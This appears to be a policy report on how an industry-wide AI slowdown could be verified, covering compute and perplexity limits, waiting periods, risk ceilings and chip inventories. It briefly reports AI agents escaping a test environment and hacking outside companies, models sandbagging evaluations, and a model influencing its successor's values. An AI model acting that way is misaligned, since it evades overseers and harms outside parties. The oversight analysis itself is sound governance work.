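# Engineering requirements for a credible industry-wide AI slowdown

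## What an AI slowdown mechanism must be able to do

An AI slowdown mechanism is a set of limits, measurements and institutions that would let AI companies, or their governments, slow the improvement of the most capable AI models, and would let each company confirm that its rivals had slowed down too. Nobody has built one. Since June 2026, staff and executives of the companies that make those models have asked for one. Much of what they want is an engineering problem, because it requires ways to measure the work done inside data centres and to stop it. The most capable general-purpose models of the day are called frontier AI, and the companies that train them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs.

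A company can announce a slowdown quickly, but it needs records, instruments and inspectors to convince a competitor who has good reason to doubt it. What these must cover depends on how the company makes its models.

### How a company makes a frontier model

Development starts with pretraining. The model, a very large set of adjustable numbers, repeatedly predicts the next token of a text (a word or part of one), as the German site KIberblick explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the numbers so that the next predictions are slightly better. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring responses more likely. A training run is the computation that produces a model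 or makes it more capable, so the term covers both stages.

Labs also do a great deal of smaller work around the big training runs. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides AI development into engineering (writing code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results). Many of those experiments are small training runs. Anthropic says large-scale progress depends mostly on how fast a lab can run experiments and how many it can run at once.

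Inference is the running of a finished model. Much of it serves customers, but the labs also run models for their own purposes. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, so some inference is now part of development. The useful category for a slowdown is therefore capabilities compute, meaning all the computing power a company uses to make models more capable, including training, experiments, data generation and the internal inference that supports them.

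A lab can use the same chips to serve customers, do capability research and do safety research. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a lab's computing power among these three uses and assumes that a lab at full speed gives half to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. A company can change that division quickly, because it can use a chip to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and to train a new model in the evening. An inspector who counts the machines in a building can therefore estimate how much work they could do, but can't tell what they were used for.

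### Why the checks start with compute

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists three main drivers of AI progress: compute, data and algorithms. Compute is the computing power used to train, study or run AI models. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and take out of a building without anything going missing, but compute is hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons for building checks on compute: frontier models need huge amounts of it, outsiders can detect it, governments can withhold it, inspectors can quantify it, and only a few companies have it. The amount required for frontier training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade.

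An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor built for training and running large AI models. A data centre houses these chips, often many thousands of them, with the power supply, cooling and network cables that let them work together on one computation. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power.

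A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with fractional parts. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or group of chips is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, notes that a rule can use either measure. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the number formats common in training. Ten thousand of them running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, though real runs fall well short of full speed. One thousand would reach the same total in a little under three years. A limit on total FLOP covers both projects, while a limit on FLOP/s could miss the slower one.

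Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt each, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. All that power turns into heat, and the equipment needed to remove it is the clearest sign that a building is a data centre. A body that wanted to count new chips would have few factories to monitor, because the supply chain is concentrated in a handful of companies. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

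Compute is an imperfect measure of capability. At each model release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The test is small and has a fixed goal, so gains of that size may not carry over to frontier training. But better software lets the same chips do more, and counting chips would not reveal that gain. Some proposals would therefore restrict certain kinds of research as well as hardware.

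### Who asked for a slowdown

An earlier call for a slowdown came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

In 2026, calls for a slowdown mechanism began coming from inside the AI labs. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. A week later employees of several competing labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).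 An early version carried 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories write that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people can understand or control them. They add that society may need "the option to buy time", but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks "the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they do not ask any company to slow down now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines,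 wrote when signing that labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one in OpenAI's July incident, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

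1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside examiners with access close to that of an employee, a continuing place inside the company. Amodei calls this the key step for making any commitment verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
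3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Amodei ranks possible global agreements by difficulty. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest of the three. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow.

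### Pause, slowdown and delay

People use "pause" and "slowdown" loosely, but they mean different things. In a pause, work on more capable models stops for a time, although companies may keep serving the models they have. In a slowdown, the work continues at a lower rate. A pause can be open-ended. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from 2025, would keep its restrictions in force until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Amodei wants a slowdown, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the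 time to negotiate with China.

A delay by one company binds nobody else. OpenAI says that it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a step needs no inspectors, but it may gain little time. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's decision to start its next pretraining run at least six weeks late delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

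A pause is easier to verify than a slowdown. In a pause, inspectors look for any compute used for capabilities work. In a slowdown, they have to measure how much was used and check it against the permitted amount, which requires something closer to an audit. Even in a pause, most chips stay on because customers still use existing models and safety research continues, so inspectors still have to distinguish capabilities work from other uses.

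### Why each company needs proof about the others

Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Even if two labs would both rather slow down together than race, each does better by racing, because it gains the lead if its rival slows and avoids falling behind if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up with the outcome they like less. Felstead adds that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that the world is safer if it stays in front.

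A promise does not change any of this, because a lab that intends to race can make the same promise. A commitment that depends on evidence could change it. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". Felstead quotes its conditions, which are demanding. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, each would have to verify that the others had stopped, and the agreement would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

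The UN Scientific Advisory Board names three purposes of verification: detecting breaches, deterring them, and giving honest parties a way to show that they comply. The third is difficult because a lab has to reveal enough about its operations to convince a rival without revealing the designs that the rival most wants.

### The test of credibility

No system of checks will catch every breach, so the standard for a slowdown mechanism cannot require certainty. A slowdown is credible if a breach is likely to be detected, and if the other parties can detect and stop it before it yields a decisive advantage, meaning a lead they can no longer counter.

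Some arithmetic shows what "likely" has to mean. Suppose that a company gains G from a breach that nobody detects and loses L if inspectors find it, and that they find it with probability p. Cheating does not pay when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which is the same as

p > G / (G + L).

If a developer would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose if caught, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching it to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, they need a chance of about 91 per cent. A decisive lead in AI might be worth far more than any fine, in which case the required probability would approach 100 per cent, which no inspectorate can guarantee.

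The second part of the test is therefore that the parties must be able to detect a breach, confirm it, decide on a response and carry it out before the cheater benefits. Gan calls the time a party has to respond to a secret advance the response window, and shows that it shrinks while an agreement is in force. In Gan's example, a leading country pauses while a rival six months behind secretly continues. The rival needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start, but only 5.74 months if it begins two years in, because both sides keep installing chips during the pause. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter a breach. Once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens in month 18.9, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start.

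The months come from a scenario with two countries and assumed payoffs, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last, but the mechanism behind them is more general. If the rival has as much compute as the leader, catching up takes 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterrence needs about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Companies that compete closely would be nearer to that case.

### Six tasks, and how one failure undoes the rest

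To pass the test, a mechanism has to do six things. It has to set a limit in terms an outsider can measure. It has to count the AI chips that could be used to break that limit, wherever they are. Inspectors have to check what those chips are doing. There have to be approval points, where a company needs a named body's approval before it takes certain steps. Someone has to be able to stop a run that should not continue. And an institution has to enforce the rules when a company breaks them.

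The 2026 proposals start with different items on this list. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, start with the limit. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not specify where the first threshold is, who would check compliance or what the penalty for a breach would be. Amodei's September plan starts with checking, and puts evaluators inside the companies before there is any common limit for them to verify.

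Neither starting point is enough alone, because each task relies on the others. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and they identify three ways it can escape control: a monitored data centre runs forbidden work, new chips go somewhere unmonitored, or existing chips are never counted. Success against one does not make up for failure against another. If inspectors verify every computation on a million declared chips but miss another 50,000, a cheat will use the ones they missed. Across eight published proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten found more attention to monitored data centres than to the other two routes.

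The harm from a badly chosen limit is harder to notice. Every company can comply and pass every inspection while models improve at the old rate through some route the limit doesn't cover. If no one can stop a run, approval is only advisory. Stopping a run slowly uses up the response time gained by early detection. If enforcement fails, L in the formula above falls to zero, and deterrence then requires certain detection. Failed enforcement also makes the chip count inaccurate even before inspections begin, because owners who expect no penalty for hiding chips have little reason to declare them.

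## Choosing what to limit and where to set the limit

Proponents of a slowdown mechanism disagree on what it should limit. Some would cap the FLOP used in a training run. Others would cap the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities work, or keep new models out of AI research for a fixed time. Still others would stop development, either at a measured level of capability or when outside assessors judge the risk too high. Inspectors can count FLOP fairly reliably, but the count is a poor guide to what a model can do. A risk assessment addresses the danger directly, but competent assessors can disagree about the same company.

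### FLOP per training run

A FLOP limit caps the amount of computation in any one training run. To enforce it, inspectors have to establish how many chips the run used, for how long, and how efficiently.

An H100's 10^15 FLOP per second is a full-speed figure. In a real run the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40 per cent utilisation, or 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs

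4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 28,900 chip-days, which is 29 days on 1,000 H100s or about five years on 16.

The 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. The two thresholds work together because a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need years to exceed the training limit. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed a much looser cap of 10^27 FLOP in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The European Union's AI Act allows training above 10^25 FLOP, but it presumes that a general-purpose model trained with that much compute poses systemic risk and requires the developer to notify the authorities and assess the model.

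| Threshold | Source | Effect above the threshold | Time with 16 H100s | Time with 1,000 H100s | Time with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI draft treaty | Ban | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties | 50 years | 289 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | Aguirre | Ban | 5,000 years | 79 years | 289 days |

Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in 2024. The treaty's limit is almost 40 times lower, so it would forbid training runs that were routine two years ago.

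A fixed limit also becomes looser over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of each FLOP. To hold capability constant, the limit has to fall by the same factor as the compute needed for a given capability. If that compute falls tenfold a year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP has to drop to 10^23 after one year and to 10^22 after two. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^23 in six months and 10^22 in 18 days, and a single H100 could reach 10^22 in less than ten months. If the required compute instead halves every eight months, the limit would fall to 1.25 × 10^23 after two years, which 16 H100s could reach in seven and a half months. In both cases, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

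One alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that fixed thresholds will catch more new models each year than the year before, while a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest run would catch 14 to 16 a year from 2025 to 2028. A relative threshold suits a reporting duty because it keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it can't slow AI development because it rises whenever a company trains a model with a larger run than any before it.

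A company can also stay within a FLOP limit by improving an existing model in stages or by spending compute on generating better training data. The treaty partly addresses this with a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for training that starts from an existing model. Experiments are harder to cover because most fall far below any of these thresholds, yet researchers use them to find the algorithms that make the limit less effective.

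### The share of compute used for capabilities

A compute cap also covers experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute used for capabilities work, which they define as any work that makes models more capable, even if it also improves safety. In their example, a company cuts this share from about two thirds to 20 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent, so its chips keep running and most of them earn revenue.

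An earlier plan, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, also limits compute for capabilities, but does so by setting minimums for other uses. A company would have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 per cent for capabilities. Raising the minimum for customers to 100 per cent would amount to a pause.

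An auditor who checks a compute cap has to know what each job was for, which is much harder to establish than how large it was. The hardest task is separating safety research from capabilities research, because much work is both. The AI Futures Project would avoid having to draw that line by requiring companies to publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with some exceptions. A company that labelled capabilities research as safety research would then fund all of it and share the benefit with every competitor. But publication could also make the safety research worse, because companies would hesitate to use their best code and newest model designs in work that rivals can read. The group therefore suggests starting with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough that misusing all of it would do little harm, and raising it once the publication rules work.

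A lab could get around a compute cap through its customers. An outside firm could use the lab's model to generate training data and sell it back, or the lab could train on its records of customers' conversations. The plan would forbid both. A company could also stockpile data before the cap begins. Engineers would also keep making inference more efficient, so each permitted chip would do more work.

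A percentage cap is weak because the compute it allows grows with the company. Suppose a company cuts its capabilities share from 64 per cent to 15 but doubles its total compute every year. After about two years and one month, it is using as much capabilities compute as it did before the cap. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests a fixed amount instead, such as 10 per cent of a company's compute spending at the end of 2026. A fixed amount would hold until better software let the company do more with the same compute.

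Some people who want more safety research think it can be expanded without cutting capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that can move compute to safety research from either customers or capability research. If the compute comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In the baseline case, taking compute only from customers cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. On those numbers, adding a cap on capabilities compute to a safety minimum would reduce the risk very little further. However, Gan's regulator also faces a deadline for every capability, so the comparison leaves out the long delays that supporters of a cap hope to achieve.

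### A waiting period for new models

AI models now do much of the work of building their successors, so a limit could restrict which models may do that work. A waiting period would bar a new model from helping to develop more capable ones for a fixed time. Amodei includes this kind of speed limit among five principles for legislation. In the passage that Lifland quotes, the waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities" and last 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. The AI Futures Project suggested a longer period of nine months, and Westover would accept six months as a stopgap.

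To check compliance, an auditor has to know when a model came into existence and what the company used it for afterwards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes establishing the date with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a model's exact weights. The company files the hash of a saved checkpoint with an auditor. During a waiting period, it may keep training that checkpoint but may otherwise use it only for safety testing. The period would be ten days at first and perhaps 90 later.

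The hash fixes a date, but it doesn't prove that nobody used the model early. To check that, the auditor needs records of what the company's chips were doing. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost every limit on the inputs to AI research depends on such records, even limits on things other than compute, because a company can always break the rule on unmonitored chips.

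If the rule covers only models significantly better than the last one, a company could make many small improvements and argue that none is significant. The version from annawang compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small improvements add up. Auditors also have to decide when a model is assisting with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. It would like exceptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exceptions if companies abused them.

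Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would amend it so that the public must have access to the model for at least 90 days before the company can use it to build a successor. Patel argues that this would help developers improve alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. A company also could not use a model for capabilities research if it was too dangerous to release, which some would regard as an advantage.

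### How much delay each limit might buy

The most detailed estimates come from the AI Futures Project, which has built a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent compute cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress driven by AI improving AI. Lifland used the same model to estimate the effects of the waiting period and of a delayed pretraining run. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), written outside the project, also uses the model. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

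| Limit | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | About 1 year to the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months to AI that fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones as in the second row | Lifland |
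| 14-day waiting period | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. His figures for the 60- to 90-day period assume that the period begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal. The milestones also differ from row to row, so the table supports only a rough ranking.

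The ranking still makes sense, because a compute cap cuts several inputs at once: experiments, AI researchers and the final training run. A waiting period leaves all the compute in place and withholds only the newest model. Gould and Bostock attribute its modest effect to research continuing with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The delay can still be longer than the waiting period, because each model that arrives late also starts work on its successor late.

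Postponing a pretraining run achieves the least because researchers keep running experiments and improving algorithms in the meantime, possibly using the chips reserved for the run. After a six-week postponement, the run uses everything they have learned, so it produces a better model than it would have six weeks earlier, which makes up for most of the lost time. Lifland suspects that the forecasting model slightly underestimates this delay.

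Such unused progress is called an overhang, which AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines as the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. A restriction on training compute leads to a later burst of progress only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then largely return to where it would have been. A six-week delay with a known end date comes close to meeting both conditions. This concern is why annawang's waiting period restricts the use of a model but lets its training continue.

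Gould and Bostock's results help check the arithmetic but not the assumptions, because they come from the same model. Other estimates are less specific. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which better algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. It predicts the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a person. In this model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, so a doubling every six months would become a doubling every twelve. The model assumes that software alone can't drive a runaway process, but that is the case that most worries many supporters of a slowdown.

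More recent evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that AI itself caused 80 per cent of the recent speed-up in the company's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50 per cent. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

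(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

By that formula, a tenfold cut in research compute with labour unchanged slows software progress by a factor of 10^0.45, or about 2.8. In the AI Futures Project's model, a tenfold cut slows overall progress by a factor of about six, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to 8. The second figure is larger partly because it includes the smaller training runs in which a company puts its new software to use. Under both approaches, limiting compute slows progress, but less than proportionally. Neither result covers how much a waiting period would delay progress, so the figures for waiting periods still depend on one group's model.

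### Measured capability and OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A capability limit would stop a company from training or using a model that scores above a certain level. It accounts for better algorithms, because a model's score reflects them regardless of how much compute the company used. One candidate measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Auditors would need access to unreleased models, and the developer would have a motive to make those models underperform, known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect most sandbagging by training a model further on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that it trained the model to underperform.

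OpenAI has proposed a measure that needs no test questions. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI models get their intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that developers should therefore use perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure. To calculate it, an evaluator shows the model N tokens of text that were not in its training data and records the probability p that the model gave to each correct token. The loss is the average of −ln p over the N tokens, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

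OpenAI measures the loss on its own internal code after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where that mean is about 50 per cent, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

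The proposal is to set "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. One such milestone would be developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

There may be little time to agree on the first limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for its models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

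A limit on loss avoids the main defect of a FLOP limit because loss improves when algorithms do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who is unsure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing but considers it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the acceleration.

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own curve in return, but argues that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't reflect what the model learns in that stage. The Rupture Brief gives Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both have a loss of about 0.904 but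 score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan expects that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more compute into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If that carried over to the leading companies, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a limit had left companies with no way to improve except the later stages of training. They would then put more effort into those stages, and the limit would probably slow them less.

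Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code and divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300. If the first has a loss of 0.80 per token, the second has a loss of about 0.62. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Both companies would also have to use the same test text, and a third party would have to keep it secret, since a developer who has the text can train on it.

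### Assessed risk

The limits discussed so far are proxies for the chance of a catastrophe, which most supporters of a slowdown care about. A risk-based limit would address that chance directly. In the AI Futures Project's version, several independent groups with employee-level access would each estimate the risk from a company's planned work over a coming period. The company would have to keep the weighted average of these estimates below a ceiling, such as 1 per cent a month.

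The group based its ceiling of 1 per cent a month for each company on an illustration. It supposed that full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and that US regulation alone could reduce this to about 40 per cent without letting China overtake. If three companies each run a 1 per cent risk every month, the chance of getting through safely is about 97 per cent for one month and about 60 per cent for 17 months. The group calls such a ceiling enormously high. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

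The argument for a risk ceiling is that it rewards anything that makes AI safer, while other limits reward only slowing down. If a company catches a model trying to influence the values of its successor, the best response is to withdraw that model, but a compute cap gives the company no particular reason to do so. Under a risk ceiling, a company could also earn permission to proceed by choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily. Another advantage is that a risk ceiling would tighten as models became more dangerous, whereas a constant compute cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak.

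Amodei's legislative principles also rely on risk assessments. Companies would assess every new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models that posed an unacceptable risk.

Westover argues that no one yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is in fact safe. Safety assessments would therefore rest on unprincipled judgement, under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and companies could continue as before with official approval. Westover also compares waiting for a bad assessment to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A rule that covers only whether a model is safe to deploy also leaves out the risk of theft, since thieves could steal a dangerous model, or the method for making one, from a company with poor security even if the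 company never deployed the model.

The two articles come from the same group, about four months apart, and they conflict less than they seem to. The earlier one describes a risk ceiling as the ideal regime, but warns that it needs more preparation than the alternatives and that a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. Westover mainly objects to relying on a risk ceiling now. Westover and Amodei disagree about what to do while the science of risk assessment is immature. Amodei would already give regulators the power to block models, while Westover would use cruder limits that don't depend on that science.

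### Combining limits and changing them

Several of these limits would work better together. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find a compute cap about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. A cap slows progress at once, while a waiting period does more in the long run because its effect grows as AI takes over more of the research. Leaving politics aside, they would adopt both. The AI Futures Project had earlier given measured capability a supporting role, with regulators using it to judge whether a compute cap is working and when to change it.

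How strict the first setting should be depends partly on when the most dangerous period will come, which nobody knows. The same group is confident that strong limits should be in place once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that this uncertainty favors adjustable limits, such as a cap that rises at a controlled rate or a tax with a variable rate, over a complete pause. A pause that comes too early uses up time when safety work is least productive, and it prevents people from learning how close the danger is.

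However, an adjustable limit is harder to police. Inspectors have to check compliance against a number that changes, and each company has a reason to lobby for a looser limit. Foreign rivals also have to trust whoever sets the limit.

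## Counting AI chips and finding undeclared ones

These limits cover only the chips that inspectors know about. The body running the slowdown therefore needs an inventory of the world's AI chips, and it has to search for any undeclared chips (those nobody has reported to it) that the inventory missed. The inventory is mostly bookkeeping, and much of it could start now. The search is harder, and it gets harder as better algorithms reduce the compute a violator needs.

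### Building the inventory

The inventory starts with each owner declaring how many AI chips it has, their type and their location. The duty has to fall on owners because some of the best-known labs rent most of their chips. The *AI Chip Owners* database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources of compute, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, so declarations from these five companies would cover most of it. Some sites have several owners, such as a technology company and outside investors, so the rules would have to make one of them responsible for the report.

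The chip makers' sales records provide a second count. The body adds up what the makers have shipped and subtracts everything it can explain:

undeclared = shipped − declared − in transit or in stock − scrapped.

Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts of uranium and plutonium. In both cases, the total is only as reliable as its least certain figure. Outsiders must estimate chip shipments from revenue and analysts' reports, and most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. A chipmaker would remove most of that uncertainty by opening its shipping records.

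Chips in transit complicate the count because makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and installation can take weeks or months more. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an essay by the same group, estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, about 16 million were running and the other 4 million, a fifth of the total, were not yet in use. Unless the body follows shipments through the assemblers, an owner could pass off hidden chips as late deliveries. Scrapped chips matter less for now because most of the stock is only a year or two old.

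Inspectors then visit the declared sites and compare serial numbers with the makers' lists. They can check a random sample rather than every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips declared at a site are missing, a random sample of n declared chips includes none of the missing ones with probability 0.99^n, so about 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of noticing, whether the site has 20,000 chips or 300,000. To have the same chance of noticing that 0.1 per cent are missing, inspectors need about 3,000 checks. Serial numbers also prevent an owner from presenting the same chips at two sites.

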